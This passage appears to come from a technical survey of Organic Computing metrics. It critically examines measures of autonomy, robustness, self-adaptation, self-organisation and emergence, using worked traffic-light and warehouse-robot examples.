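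Suppose the operator of the intersection above may also override all four settings directly. *V*ₑ then rises from 5 to 25 bits and α falls from 0.75 to −0.25, but β stays at 0.95 as long as the operator doesn't use the override. The two degrees resolve the apparent contradiction in "controlled self-organisation" by measuring the power to intervene separately from its use. They don't show how much autonomy a system should have, since Schmeck gives no thresholds for "small" and "high".

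### Where the number misleads

The static degree depends heavily on how engineers describe the system. Suppose they add 20 bits of settings that have no influence on traffic, such as the format of the log file. *V*ᵢ doubles to 40 bits and α rises from 0.75 to 0.875, although nothing changes for drivers or the operator. A finer scale has a similar effect. If the controller can set each value to a tenth of a second instead of a full second, each setting has 320 possible values, *V*ᵢ grows to about 33 bits and α to 0.85. A large network can also score close to full autonomy merely because it is large. Forty intersections with 20 bits each have 800 bits of settings, and if the operator gives all of them one common 5-bit goal, α is 0.994.

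The measure also counts the operator's options regardless of their effect. One operator might have a single switch that returns the intersection to a safe fixed plan, which counts as 1 bit and gives an α of 0.95. Another might have 5 bits of options that barely affect the lights, which gives an α of 0.75. By this measure, the second intersection leaves more to its operator, but most people would rather be responsible for the first.

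The dynamic degree has a different limitation. It is the same for an operator who watches for an hour and sees no reason to intervene as for one whose connection to the lights has failed. Neither sends anything, so β is 1 in both cases. The static degree distinguishes the two cases only if the designers provided no means of intervention, in which case α is 1. If the design includes the means but the cable is broken, α is still 0.75. Both values are the same if the operator has a working connection but doesn't know that anything is wrong.

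If a stuck detector stops the intersection from adapting and the operator also does nothing, both integrals are zero, so β is undefined even though someone should be checking the intersection.

α measures delegation, or how much detail the operator no longer has to specify. *V*ₑ limits control, because somebody with 5 bits can choose among at most 32 instructions at a time. But α doesn't show whether any of these instructions would stop unwanted behaviour, whether they would work quickly enough or whether the operator would know which to choose. Schmeck seems aware of this. The talk describes controllability and the various "self-" properties as "orthogonal requirements", and lists as an open research question whether control by objectives works at all. A team that reports the degree of autonomy as evidence of human control should therefore also test whether the operator can use the available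 instructions to control the system.

### Robustness as lost utility

When a system leaves the acceptance space, its utility may drop a little or a lot, and it may take minutes or hours to return. Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues propose a measure that covers both depth and duration in *Quantitative Robustness* (2017). They had observed a similar pattern in sensor networks, computing grids and traffic control, where utility drops quickly after a disturbance and then recovers more slowly, provided the system has suitable recovery mechanisms.

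The measure compares the actual utility *U*(*t*) with a baseline *B*(*t*), which can be the target utility, the lowest acceptable utility or the result of a reference run without the disturbance. The loss is the area between the two curves from the start of the disturbance to its end,

*D* = ∫(*B*(*t*) − *U*(*t*)) d*t*,

and the robustness during the disturbance is the share of the baseline that the system still delivered,

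*R*ₐ = ∫*U*(*t*) d*t* / ∫*B*(*t*) d*t*.

*R*ₐ normally lies between 0 and 1, but it can exceed 1 if a disturbance moves the system from a mediocre configuration to a better one. A long-term value, *R*ₗ, applies the same ratio to the time after the disturbance, until utility returns to its target.

Kantert and colleagues distinguish *passive* from *active* robustness. A tower in the wind is passively robust because it stays bent for as long as the wind blows. In active robustness, a control mechanism counteracts the deviation while the disturbance lasts. Passive robustness is characterised by how fast and how far performance drops, and active robustness by how fast it recovers.

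Suppose 100 cars a minute normally pass through the town centre, and an accident blocks a road from 8:00 to 8:40. With fixed signal plans, the flow drops to 60 and stays there, so the network delivers 2,400 of the usual 4,000 cars and *R*ₐ is 0.6. With adaptive lights, the flow stays at 60 for ten minutes, climbs steadily to 90 over the next twenty and remains there for the last ten. The network then delivers 600 + 1,500 + 900 = 3,000 cars, and *R*ₐ is 0.75. Of this, 0.6 is passive and 0.15, or 600 cars, comes from active recovery.

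If a tow truck clears the road after ten minutes, the adaptive lights have had no time to help and score only 0.6. If the road stays closed for two hours, they score 0.85. The system and its response are the same in both cases, so a robustness value means little unless the length of the disturbance is also given. Kantert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of end point affects the result.

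Very different disruptions can also produce the same value. A complete standstill for ten minutes followed by thirty minutes of normal traffic gives 0.75, and so does a steady flow of 75 cars a minute, although the difference would matter to an ambulance driver.

The verbal classes that accompany the measure are easy to confuse with Schmeck's. Kantert and colleagues call a system strongly robust if it recovers to an acceptable level during the disturbance and returns to its target afterwards. Schmeck would call such a system adaptive, because it left the acceptance space. In Kantert and colleagues' newer scheme, a system that recovers only when the disturbance ends is partially robust, with a certain "elasticity".

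### Three test applications

Kantert and colleagues tried the measure on three simulated applications.

| Application and disturbance | Control mechanism | *R*ₐ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network, faulty or malicious nodes | Standard routing | 30% |
| | Routing by trust | 91% |
| | Routing by trust, with second chances | 89% |
| Computing grid, agents that abort most of their work | Trust ratings | 73% |
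| Computing grid, agents that refuse all work | Trust ratings | 97% |
| Road network, one blocked road | Fixed signal plans | 75% |
| | Adaptive green times | 79% |
| | Adaptive green times and route advice | 90% |

In the sensor network, battery-powered nodes pass data packets from one to the next until they reach a central node, and utility is the share of packets that arrive. Under attack, it fell to about 30% with standard routing. With the trust mechanism, nodes rated the neighbours they relied on and isolated the bad ones, and delivery recovered to nearly 100% while the attack continued. The paper gives an *R*ₐ of 70% for standard routing, but the correct value from its own figures is 30%, because 112 out of a possible 160 was lost.

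The computing grid consisted of 100 cooperative agents that processed parts of each other's jobs. Utility was the speed-up compared with each agent doing all its own work. Without an attack, the speed-up was about 12. Then 100 egoistic agents joined, accepted every task and aborted 80% of them. When they stayed permanently, the speed-up settled at about 9.5, a long-term robustness of 79%. When the attack ended after 40,000 time steps, long-term robustness was 95%. (Kantert and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels of these two cases in their formulas, but their graph shows which is which.) Agents that refused all work did far less damage because the others could identify them more easily.

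The traffic test used a simulated network of 27 intersections, with one road between two districts closed for 40 minutes. With fixed signal plans, flow averaged 5,250 vehicles an hour, against a baseline of 7,000. Adaptive green times raised the average to 5,534, while advising drivers of other routes had a considerably larger effect, raising it to 6,312.

This test also shows how hard it can be to separate passive from active robustness. Kantert and colleagues classify adaptive green times as passive because they don't counter the blockage itself, and only route advice as active. But their general definition of active robustness also covers green times, because an observer and controller change them. Some of the four-point gain over fixed plans may not be robustness, since the adaptive lights also did better without a disturbance and every version had the same baseline.

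### The need for an agreed utility function

All these percentages depend on the chosen utility, as the sensor network shows. Kantert and colleagues also measured the number of transmitted packets, which determines battery life. By this measure, the trust mechanism that had done best on delivery wasn't robust. It rerouted traffic over longer paths and kept using them after the attack, so transmissions settled at 105 packets a second, up from 77 before the attack. The version with second chances lost slightly more packets during the attack but later returned to shorter routes. Kantert and colleagues prefer this version when both delivery and the number of transmissions matter, but they leave open how to combine several utilities into one.

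Even with a single goal, the robustness score depends on where the utility scale has its zero. The measure requires higher numbers to be better, but fewer transmissions are better, so Kantert and colleagues subtracted the number of transmissions from 120. The utility then fell from 43 to 15, giving a long-term robustness of 35%. If they had subtracted from 150, the utility would have fallen from 73 to 45, and the same behaviour would have scored 62%. The measure fails altogether with the negative of the average waiting time, a natural utility for the town, because doubling the average wait from 30 to 60 seconds gives a ratio of −60/−30, or 200%. Kantert and colleagues say that the ratios allow some comparison between different systems because they have no units, but this holds only if zero utility means something similar in each system.

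The people affected may also disagree about where to measure. On the blocked road, flow dropped to zero under all three versions of traffic control, including the one that scored 90% for the whole network.

*A Decision-based Perspective on Assessing System Robustness* makes the more basic objection that engineers don't need a separate figure for robustness, because they can choose the design with the highest expected utility over all the conditions it may meet. The measures it criticises include ratios of disturbed to normal performance. Suppose one road network carries 120 cars a minute normally and 90 after an accident, keeping 75% of its flow, while another carries 100 and then 80, keeping 80%. The ratio favours the second network, although it carries fewer cars in both conditions. Using a common baseline, as in the traffic test, avoids this mistake, but the figure then mixes robustness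 with general performance.

The objection seems right to me for choosing between designs, to the extent that engineers know how likely each disturbance is. But an operator has to decide during an accident whether to step in, and it helps to see whether utility is still falling or has begun to recover.

### The need for a known disturbance

In a simulation, the experimenters know when a disturbance starts and ends because they caused it. Kantert and colleagues concede that their measure applies only when somebody can observe the disturbance. If a faulty software update slowly makes the signal plans worse, nobody knows where to start the integral. The operator would have to detect the fault by other means before measuring how well the system had coped with it.

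The baseline poses a similar problem. Kantert and colleagues reran the computing grid experiment without the attack, but a town can't repeat a Tuesday morning without the accident. It would have to estimate the missing curve from a simulator or from earlier Tuesdays, and any error in the estimate changes the result. If traffic is light because of a school holiday, a baseline from term time makes a network that is working normally look disturbed.

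Kantert and colleagues also list the strength of a disturbance among three things a measure of robustness must take into account, though they note that it is often hard to quantify. Neither of their formulas includes it. A score of 75% after a major accident may reflect better control than 90% after a minor one, so scores are comparable only between systems that faced the same disturbance. The scores therefore suit tests before installation, where engineers can repeat one accident under several controllers. During operation, an operator who has neither an agreed utility nor a known disturbance needs other signals, such as the metrics that Goller and Tomforde compute from configurations alone.

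## Measuring self-adaptation from changes in configuration

Engineers measured self-adaptation before anyone computed metrics from configurations alone. "Criteria for the evaluation of self-\* systems" (Kaddoum, Raibulet and colleagues, 2010) draws its criteria from several case studies. The asterisk stands for any ending, as in self-adaptive or self-healing. Some of the criteria cover a system's design, and others its performance while it runs.

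### Working time against adaptation time

One of the runtime metrics divides the time a system spends on its work by the time it spends on adapting:

WAT = working time / adaptation time.

A server that works for 55 minutes of an hour and reconfigures itself for the other five scores 11, the ratio of working time to adaptation time. Goller reports that Kaddoum and colleagues form similar ratios for response time, quality of response, processor load and communication load, each comparing normal phases with adaptation phases.

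Calculating these ratios requires telling working time apart from adaptation time. This is reasonable for a server that stops to restart, but Prothmann's intersections in Hamburg kept switching their lamps while the controller searched for new plans, so the same minutes were both. Goller adds that the ratio doesn't apply to distributed systems in which only some parts are adapting, which is usually the case in a town with forty intersections.

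Other metrics require someone to judge the results of adaptation. Goller describes one by Reinecke and colleagues that adds up the benefit at every step where the benefit rose or held steady, then divides by the number of steps compared. Somebody first has to put a number on the benefit of every decision. Becker and colleagues score how far a system misses a requirement, such as a maximum temperature. A town could score its traffic lights on average delay in the same way, but that would only show that delays are long, not whether the lights are adapting in an unusual way.

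In *ASMS*, Kraaijveld and Raibulet (2023) base their metrics on static and dynamic analysis of program code. This suits developers who own the code, but an operator whose network contains controllers from several manufacturers may not have access to it.

### Five requirements and one core assumption

Goller wanted metrics that an outsider could apply to many kinds of system, and set five requirements for them:

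1. They need no expert knowledge, for example of the system's goal or field of application.
2. They need no knowledge of internal states.
3. They need no knowledge of the system's structure or of how its components depend on each other.
4. They need no knowledge of the outcome of adaptation.
5. An observer can compute them at runtime, and they identify unusual events with no delay or an acceptable one.

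Of the existing metrics Goller reviewed, only the entropy-based ones qualify, and only if the observer treats configurations as the system's states. The new metrics meet the second, third and fourth requirements because configurations are their only input.

Because of this restriction, much depends on the core assumption. The argument is that unexpected behaviour results from unusual self-adaptation, and that unusual self-adaptation appears as large configuration changes in many subsystems. Either claim can be wrong. Goller names emergence as a second source of changed behaviour, and it can occur while every setting stays the same.

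Small changes can also have large effects. Suppose 16 cars arrive at a light in each cycle, and a green time of 32 seconds is just long enough to let them all through. If the controller cuts it to 30 seconds, the queue grows by one car every cycle, even though a two-second change looks like normal operation.

According to Goller, if a metric stays between 0 and 2, then varies between 6 and 10 for a while, the meaningful information is when the higher period began and ended and how large the change was relative to the earlier values. In general, the metrics cannot show whether adaptation is stable, safe or appropriate.

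Four traffic lights along one road are enough to test the definitions. Each has a single setting, the green time for the main road, which can be from 10 to 60 seconds. The lights start at 10, 30, 10 and 30 seconds.

### Configuration stability

This metric compares each subsystem with its own past and then looks at how many have changed. For each light, the observer takes the readings in the current window of *M* time steps and those in an earlier window, which ends *L* steps before the current one. A method called kernel density estimation turns each set of readings into a smooth distribution by placing a small bell curve *K* on every reading *x*ᵢ and averaging the curves:

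*f*(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*).

Here *n* is the number of readings and the bandwidth *h* sets the width of the curves. The light counts as *active* if the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeds a threshold *ε*.

Goller relies on statistical software to choose the bandwidth *h*. Common rules for choosing *h* scale it with the spread of the readings, so *h* is zero for a light that has kept one setting for the whole window. Someone then has to set a minimum by hand.

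The second half of the calculation comes from Kinoshita, who proposed it for detecting abnormal changes in systems of many agents. With *n*ₜ active subsystems out of *N* at time *t*, the steps are:

- activity factor: *z*ₜ = (2*n*ₜ − *N* + 1) / 2*N*
- fluctuation: *ξ*ₜ = *z*ₜ − the average of the last *M* values of *z*
- configuration stability: *ν*ₜ = the variance of the last *M* values of *ξ*

The activity factor simplifies to *n*ₜ/*N* − (*N* − 1)/2*N*, where the second term is constant as long as the membership is fixed. Subtracting the average removes this constant, so *ν* depends only on the share of active subsystems. In an open system, the second term changes slightly whenever a subsystem joins or leaves, for example from 0.375 with four lights to 0.4 with five.

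The name is misleading, because a high value is a sign of instability. A low value isn't a reliable sign of stability, because *ν* is 0 both when none of the four lights is ever active (the share is always 0) and when all four keep moving to new settings and are active at every step (the share is always 1). An operator can tell these cases apart by looking at the share itself, which the calculation already produces.

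Regular oscillation causes a similar problem. If a light alternates between 10 and 50 seconds every minute, both windows soon contain about equal numbers of each setting, and the light no longer counts as active. This gap matters because *On the stability of (self-)adaptive behaviour in continuously changing environments* presents oscillation as one of the dangers that make such a metric necessary.

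### Configuration variability and coherence

Two further metrics compare the lights with each other at a single moment. *Configuration variability* measures how tightly the configurations cluster. For a given number of clusters *k*, an algorithm groups the configurations, and the observer calculates the average distance from the members of each cluster to its centre. The average of these distances over the *k* clusters is *s*ₖ. Because the best number of clusters changes over time, Goller repeats the calculation for every *k* from 1 to *k*ₘₐₓ, which is √*N* rounded up, and takes the average:

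*c*ᵥ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … ) / *k*ₘₐₓ.

With four lights, *k*ₘₐₓ is 2. A single cluster has its centre at 20 seconds, and every light is 10 seconds from it, so *s*₁ = 10. Two clusters fit the lights exactly, so *s*₂ = 0 and the variability is 5.

Goller and Tomforde's shorter 2023 definition adds up the distances within a cluster but does not divide the sum by the cluster's size. The same four lights then score 20, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

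Both versions also depend on the number of subsystems. If a fifth light joins with a green time of 30 seconds, the thesis version falls from 5 to 3.2, mainly because *k*ₘₐₓ rises from 2 to 3. An operator of an open system could mistake this drop for a change in how the lights adapt.

*Configuration coherence* is simpler. If *v* is the variance of all current configurations, then

coherence = 1 / (1 + *v*).

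Coherence is 1 when the configurations are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. For example, green times of 10, 30, 10 and 30 seconds have a variance of 100 and a coherence of 1/101, or about 0.01.

If the engineer records the same green times in minutes, the variance is only 0.028 and the coherence is about 0.97. The unit also affects how the coherence develops over time, which Goller says is what matters, rather than the value itself. If the variance doubles, the coherence halves when the green times are in seconds but drops by only 3% when they are in minutes. An alarm that works for one unit may therefore never sound for the other. Dividing each setting by its possible range before the calculation would remove the dependence on units. It would also help when a configuration contains several settings, because otherwise the one with the largest numerical spread dominates the variance.

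*Adaptation coherence* applies the same formula only to subsystems that have changed their configuration since the last observation. Goller describes changes as coherent if they are close to each other, but the formula uses only the new settings, not the size or direction of the changes. Suppose one light goes from 10 to 30 seconds and another from 30 to 50. Both have added 20 seconds, but the coherence is 1/101 because their new settings differ. If one light goes from 10 to 30 and another from 50 to 30, the coherence is 1 because their new settings match, even though they have moved in opposite directions.

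A light that changes alone always scores 1, however large the change. When no light changes, Goller repeats the last value, so the number an operator sees may be an hour old.

### Parameter usage and configuration divergence

*Global parameter usage* compares the range of values that a setting took in the current window with the range it could take. The green time can span 50 seconds and has spanned 20, from 10 to 30, so the usage is 20/50 = 0.4. *Average parameter usage* does this for each light separately and averages the results:

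average usage = (sum of the ranges used by the individual lights) / (number of lights × possible range).

As long as each light keeps its own setting, every individual range is 0 and so is the average.

The global version depends entirely on the two most extreme readings. If one light in a town stays at 10 seconds and another at 60, the value stays at 1 whatever the other lights do. The average version avoids this problem, but a single light has little effect on it in a large network. In a town with forty lights, one light that jumps by 40 seconds raises the average by only 0.02.

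Goller calculates both versions separately for each setting, because the volume of all used settings together would be zero whenever one of them stayed constant. For cyclic settings, subtracting the minimum from the maximum can overstate the range. In a 90-second cycle, for example, lights that start 88 seconds and 2 seconds after a reference point are only 4 seconds apart, not 86.

*Configuration divergence* pools the readings of all subsystems and compares the current window with an earlier one:

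*cd*ₜ = ½ [KL(*P*, *Q*) + KL(*Q*, *P*)],

where *P* is the earlier distribution and *Q* the current one. It is the direct descendant of the measure in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt*. That article lists as an advantage that the measure needs neither bins nor a known disturbance to trigger it. The thesis defines the earlier window slightly oddly, with a length of *L* instead of *M*, so the two windows have equal lengths only if the observer chooses *L* = *M*.

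### Two lights change at the same time

At 8:00, the first and third lights change from 10 to 50 seconds and stay there, so the four settings are now 50, 30, 50 and 30. Suppose the observer takes one reading a minute, with *M* = *L* = 5, and has chosen *ε* so that a light becomes active when three of its five current readings are new. Both lights are then active from 8:02 to 8:06. By 8:07, most readings in the earlier window are new too, so the lights are no longer active.

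| Metric | Before 8:00 | Highest value during the change | At 8:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration stability | 0 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Configuration variability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Configuration coherence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adaptation coherence | last value | 1 | 1 (repeated) |
| Global parameter usage | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average parameter usage | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Configuration divergence | 0 | 2.7 bits | 0 |

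Two of the four lights have changed their green time by 40 seconds, but variability and configuration coherence have stayed the same. Both measures compare the lights only with each other, and the new settings are exactly as far apart as the old ones. Adaptation coherence is at its maximum because the two lights that changed have the same new setting.

The other four metrics respond, though not always when an operator would expect. Configuration stability rises to 0.030 at 8:03, falls back to 0.020, and peaks at 0.058 at 8:07, just after the lights stop being active. An operator who looks for a changing light at the time of the peak won't find one. If the lights had been active for much longer than the five-minute window, the beginning and end of their activity would have produced equal peaks.

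The divergence of 2.7 bits depends on the smoothing, which gives each missing setting a share of 1%. A share of 0.1% would give 4.5 bits for the same event.

Goller concludes from simulations that a single metric seldom detects unusual events precisely enough in every situation, and therefore combines several. The example supports this, but the metrics are not independent, because they all use the same configurations.

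### Choosing windows and thresholds

Configuration stability needs three tuning parameters, *M*, *L* and *ε*. Configuration divergence needs only *M* and *L*, and parameter usage needs only a window length. The basic forms of coherence and variability need none. Goller argues that tuning does not violate the first requirement because an ordinary user can find suitable values by experiment.

In the suggested method, the user builds a simulation of the system, records its configurations, and inserts large artificial changes into the data of some subsystems at known times. The user then runs an optimisation to find the parameters that produce the clearest peaks at those times, repeats the process with changes at different times, and adopts the values that come up most often. In *On the stability of (self-)adaptive behaviour*, the artificial changes affected 10% of the subsystems for ten time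 steps.

Building a faithful simulation of a town's traffic lights requires knowing a good deal about them already. The method also tunes the metric to sudden jumps, so it gives no assurance about slow drift, such as when a faulty update lengthens a green time by one second a day. If the system's normal behaviour already mixes busy and quiet periods, there may be no parameters that separate normal from abnormal adaptation, and the metric is then not applicable, according to the article. Traffic has busy and quiet periods every day, so a town should test whether suitable parameters exist before it relies on the metric.

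The five-minute windows in the example are also too short for a real intersection. In the traffic simulation of *To Adapt or Not to Adapt*, each controller had to keep a signal plan for at least two full cycles of 60 to 100 seconds each, so an intersection could use at most 15 different configurations in half an hour. Half an hour was the shortest window that gave a meaningful distribution, but a window that long is slow to reflect a change.

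More settings make the problem worse. A few readings may be enough to estimate the distribution of one green time, but they are spread thinly over all possible combinations of four settings. Goller recommends leaving out less important settings or monitoring each setting separately. Separate monitoring can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a long green on both roads at once.

Most of the metrics also require all subsystems to have the same settings. Of those that use configurations, only stability works for a mixed system, because it compares each subsystem with itself. Even the two Hamburg intersections that Prothmann simulated would cause difficulties, since one has three arms and the other four. Goller suggests restricting the analysis to settings that all subsystems share, or to one type of subsystem at a time. Either way, the observer needs to know a little about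 the system, namely which settings correspond to each other.

### How much adaptation to expect

None of these metrics shows how much a system should adapt. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt* raised this question in 2020. According to the article, designers often assume that self-adaptation is always desirable because every change is meant to improve the utility function. Few set a maximum number of adaptations, so in practice the limit is how often the control mechanism runs.

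The article gives two reasons why more adaptation can be worse. One is that it can make the system less stable, because a change in one subsystem can set off a chain reaction of adaptations in its neighbours.

The other reason is acceptance by the people who deal with the system. Drivers who can't predict a light, like the commuter at the long red light, may think it is broken even if the average wait has become shorter. The article argues for this second reason but doesn't test it. Its three experiments are simulations, and none measures what users think. The problem also doesn't arise where nobody interacts with the system directly, as in a data centre at night.

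This leads to the proposal of an expected degree of adaptation, which would define how many changes, and how severe, people should tolerate in a given situation. In the town, the operator might expect a divergence of about 2 bits at 7:45 on a weekday and almost none at three in the morning on a Sunday. A reading of 2 bits would then be normal on the weekday but a reason to look more closely on the Sunday. This would account for the rush hour, which otherwise violates the assumption that changes are small in normal operation.

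An expected degree could also provide a lower limit. Suppose a fault freezes half the traffic detectors before the rush hour. The affected lights stop adapting, and the divergence at 7:45 is 0.3 bits instead of 2. Under the core assumption, this low value is reassuring, but it is actually a warning because the situation normally requires more adaptation. I think this is the best argument for the proposal, although the article concentrates on too much adaptation.

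The difficulty is defining the situation. The article's traffic experiment compared each half-hour of a simulated stadium event with half an hour from a separate run without the event. A real town would need such a reference for rush hours, school holidays, snow and many other conditions, and a way to recognise which applied. Goller's later framework avoids this work by comparing the present mainly with the recent past. This makes it easier to transfer to a new system, but the operator must judge whether a change was to be expected.

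Finer categories are not always better, either. If the town treats "major accident" as a situation of its own, heavy adaptation after an accident is expected and triggers no alarm. This helps when the operator already knows about the accident, but a change in the lights may be the operator's first sign of it.

Chen and colleagues, whose work the article discusses, limit adaptation more directly. They borrow the idea of technical debt from software engineering and use a score for the expected costs and returns to decide whether the system may adapt. Tomforde and Goller object that this method balances given performance indicators without considering stability or acceptance. Their own proposal does not yet include a finished alternative. They leave open whether an optimal degree of adaptation exists, and expect that quality figures from the utility function would not be enough to determine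 it.

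## Measuring self-organisation, emergence and mutual influence

A component's configuration doesn't show which other components it is working with. If the middle intersection of a green wave changes partners at noon and its current signal plan suits both arrangements, no metric computed from settings will change. A queue can also spread across three intersections while all the lights keep their plans, and a longer green at one light can worsen the results at the next.

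The change of partners is self-organisation because it alters the links between subsystems. The spreading queue is an emergent pattern. The effect of the longer green is *mutual influence*, which Goller and Tomforde define as one subsystem's decisions affecting another, for example how far the other achieves its utility. A jam behind roadworks is an emergent pattern even if no partnership changes, and a change of partners may have little effect on the traffic. Two neighbouring intersections can influence each other without exchanging messages, because cars leaving one soon arrive at the other.

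### Changes in who sends messages to whom

*Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime* (Tomforde, Kantert and Sick, 2017) equates a system's structure with the relations among its subsystems. It assumes that subsystems have to exchange messages to set up or change a relation. If so, an observer can follow self-organisation by recording the messages, without knowing how any controller makes its decisions.

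An earlier method from the same group compared graphs of the system. One graph contained every possible communication path, another the paths on which messages had passed, and a third the partnerships, meaning pairs of subsystems with a stable agreement. The measure was the number of links that appeared in only one of two graphs, divided by the number of subsystems. If four intersections in a ring have four possible links and two of these are partnerships, the result is 2/4 = 0.5, and a third partnership lowers it to 0.25. Researchers tried the method on a network of smart cameras at start-up, during disturbances and after recovery. But the observer had to know which messages concerned partnerships, and a partnership that ended and resumed within one period could not be detected as a change.

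The 2017 method treats each message as a data point with a sender, a receiver, a size and a time. The observer estimates the distribution of these attributes in the current window and in a reference window. The degree of self-organisation is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The method doesn't require graphs or knowledge of what the messages mean.

Suppose the middle intersection has four neighbours and normally exchanges ten "hello" messages with each of them per window to check that they are still there. Each link carries a quarter of the messages. At noon, the intersection negotiates a green wave with its northern neighbour, which takes another 20 messages. That link now carries 30 of 60 messages, or half, and the other three carry a sixth each. The divergence rises from 0 to about 0.2 bits. It returns to 0 once the two intersections have agreed and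 both windows contain only hello messages again.

The metric therefore measures reorganisation, not how organised the town is. A town with six stable green waves scores 0, and so does a town with none. The score also depends on the relative frequency of messages rather than their number. If the middle intersection sends ten extra messages to every neighbour, each link still carries a quarter of the total and the divergence over links stays at 0. Tomforde and colleagues acknowledge this problem for systems where all subsystems meet at fixed intervals and broadcast to everyone. They suggest looking for regular peaks in the number of messages instead.

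Ignoring what messages mean can also cause false alarms. If a faulty intersection starts sending long diagnostic reports to one neighbour, the distribution changes just as it would during a negotiation. The operator can check a sample of messages if they are readable, but the method is meant for systems where they may not be.

The article defines self-organisation as an "unexpected or unpredictable change" of the distribution, but its main example is quite predictable. In the morning, most cars drive towards the centre, and in the afternoon most drive out, so the best green waves switch direction around midday. The formula measures the difference between two windows, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. To pick out the unexpected part, an operator would need an expected value for noon, as with self-adaptation.

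The reference window can slide along with the current one or stay fixed. Tomforde and colleagues expect a fixed reference to make slow changes easier to detect but oscillation harder to detect, and suggest using both kinds of reference. They propose a certain number of the control mechanism's decision cycles as a starting point for the window's length.

To exclude organisation imposed from outside, the observer ignores messages to and from external units. A fully centralised town would then score 0, since its intersections would exchange only hello messages with each other. The method assumes that the observer can see every message and that nobody fakes a sender, which is a strong assumption for an open system.

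A high score isn't a sign of quality. Tomforde and colleagues report from earlier work on green waves that full self-organisation did not help in some cases, while full centralisation was too slow, which led to hybrid approaches. Their article describes how the metric should behave in traffic but contains no experiment, and a message-based metric failed when researchers later tried it on traffic.

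### Organisation as the information needed for prediction

*Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) proposes a definition from physics that doesn't require looking at messages. Under this definition, a system has organised itself if predicting it optimally takes more information than before, and if at least part of the increase comes from inside the system.

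They first argue that a fall in entropy is not enough to show self-organisation. Some physical systems at low temperature have very low entropy but no discernible organisation, while living organisms are organised and never in a low-entropy state. Some biological structures form because entropy increases.

Their alternative, *statistical complexity*, is the average amount of information about the past that an ideal forecaster needs to keep. For any point in the system, the observer collects the recent events that could have influenced it. Two such pasts belong to the same group, or *causal state*, if they give the same probabilities for what happens next, so merging them loses no information useful for prediction. The statistical complexity *C* is the entropy of the causal states.

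A single traffic light shows how *C* can be low for both rigid order and pure noise. If the light is always green, there is only one causal state, and *C* is 0 bits. If it switches at random, like a tossed coin, its past does not help predict its future, so there is again one state and *C* is 0. If it runs through four phases of equal length in a fixed order, predicting it requires knowing the current phase, and *C* is 2 bits.

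Shalizi and colleagues tested it on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. Their grids had 300 × 300 cells in four colours. A cell moved on to the next colour if at least *T* of its eight neighbours already had that colour. Starting from random colours, the grid developed small oscillating patches at *T* = 1, rotating spirals at *T* = 2, turbulent waves at *T* = 3 and static blocks of colour at *T* = 4. Most people would call the spirals the most organised, followed by the turbulence. Averaged over 30 runs per threshold, *C* rose to a plateau in all four cases. The plateau was highest for the spirals, followed by the turbulence, the blocks and the oscillating patches.

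The result supports the measure where intuition is clear. However, the test was easy in one important respect, because the grids received no input and any organisation had to come from inside. Shalizi and colleagues write that they lack a way to separate internal from external causes when the input has structure of its own. Traffic is highly structured, with arrivals at 7:45 a.m. following patterns that are absent at 3 a.m., so a rise in *C* may come from the commuters rather than the lights.

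A town would also supply too little data. Each step of the simulation gave 90,000 examples of a past and its future, all produced by the same rule. Forty intersections would give only forty examples per step, and because their layouts differ, those examples may not follow the same rule. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* extends the definition from grids to networks, as a town would require, but does not solve the shortage of data.

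The two proposals also differ on the grids. Each cell has the same eight neighbours for the whole run, so the pattern of interactions between cells never changes. The spirals therefore involve no self-organisation under the structural definition of Tomforde and colleagues. Shalizi and colleagues measure something closer to what Organic Computing calls emergence.

### Emergence as a fall in entropy

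In *Quantitative Emergence*, Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006) define emergence as the formation of order from disorder, based on self-organisation. They point out that people can judge intuitively whether order has formed by looking at a self-organising system, but a technical system needs an automatic test, so they place "emergence detectors" in an observer/controller architecture.

The measure that goes with this definition is the entropy of some observable attribute at the start minus its entropy at the end:

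*M* = *H*(start) − *H*(end).

Suppose each of eight robots can be in any of four zones of a warehouse. With two robots in each zone, the entropy is 2 bits. If they then gather in two zones, four in each, the entropy falls to 1 bit, so *M* is 1 bit. If all eight gather in one zone instead, the entropy falls to 0 and *M* is 2 bits. A negative *M* would mean that the robots had dispersed.

The entropy can also fall when no robot has moved. Suppose the observer stops recording zones and records only whether each robot is in the western or the eastern half of the warehouse. Eight evenly spread robots now count as four in the west and four in the east, and the entropy drops from 2 bits to 1. A correction removes the part of the drop that comes from the changed description:

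*M* = *H*(start) − *H*(end) − Δ*H*(view).

Here Δ*H*(view) is 1 bit, so *M* is 0, as it should be.

The correction is harder to calculate when the robots and the description change together. Gershenson and Heylighen argue in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear self-organising or "self-disorganizing" depending on the level of description. For example, in a larger warehouse with four zones in each half, eight robots might start with two in each western zone and end with four in one western zone and four in one eastern zone. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 when measured by zone, so order has increased, but it rises from 0 bits to 1 when measured by half, so order has decreased.

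If the observer switches from zones to halves during this move, Δ*H*(view) is 2 bits when calculated from the first arrangement and 0 when calculated from the second. The corrected *M* is therefore either −1 or +1. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the description fixed, or by recalculating the history whenever the description changes.

Like entropy, *M* does not depend on which values occur. It stays at 0 if four robots move from zone 1 to zone 3 and four move from zone 2 to zone 4. *Quantitative Emergence: A Refined Approach Based on Divergence Measures* (Fisch, Janicke and colleagues, 2010) uses divergences, which do detect this move. If each empty zone is given a share of 1%, the symmetric divergence is about 5.4 bits.

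Symmetric divergence shows the operator how much has changed, but not whether order has grown or shrunk. It is about 1.3 bits both when the robots gather from four zones into two and when they spread out again. The entropy difference shows the direction of the change, so a display could usefully include both measures.

### One word for two opposite measures

In complexity science, the word emergence can mean nearly the reverse. Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, define it as the information that a process produces. They measure it as Shannon entropy, divided by the largest possible entropy so that it lies between 0 and 1:

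*E* = *H* / log₂ *b*,

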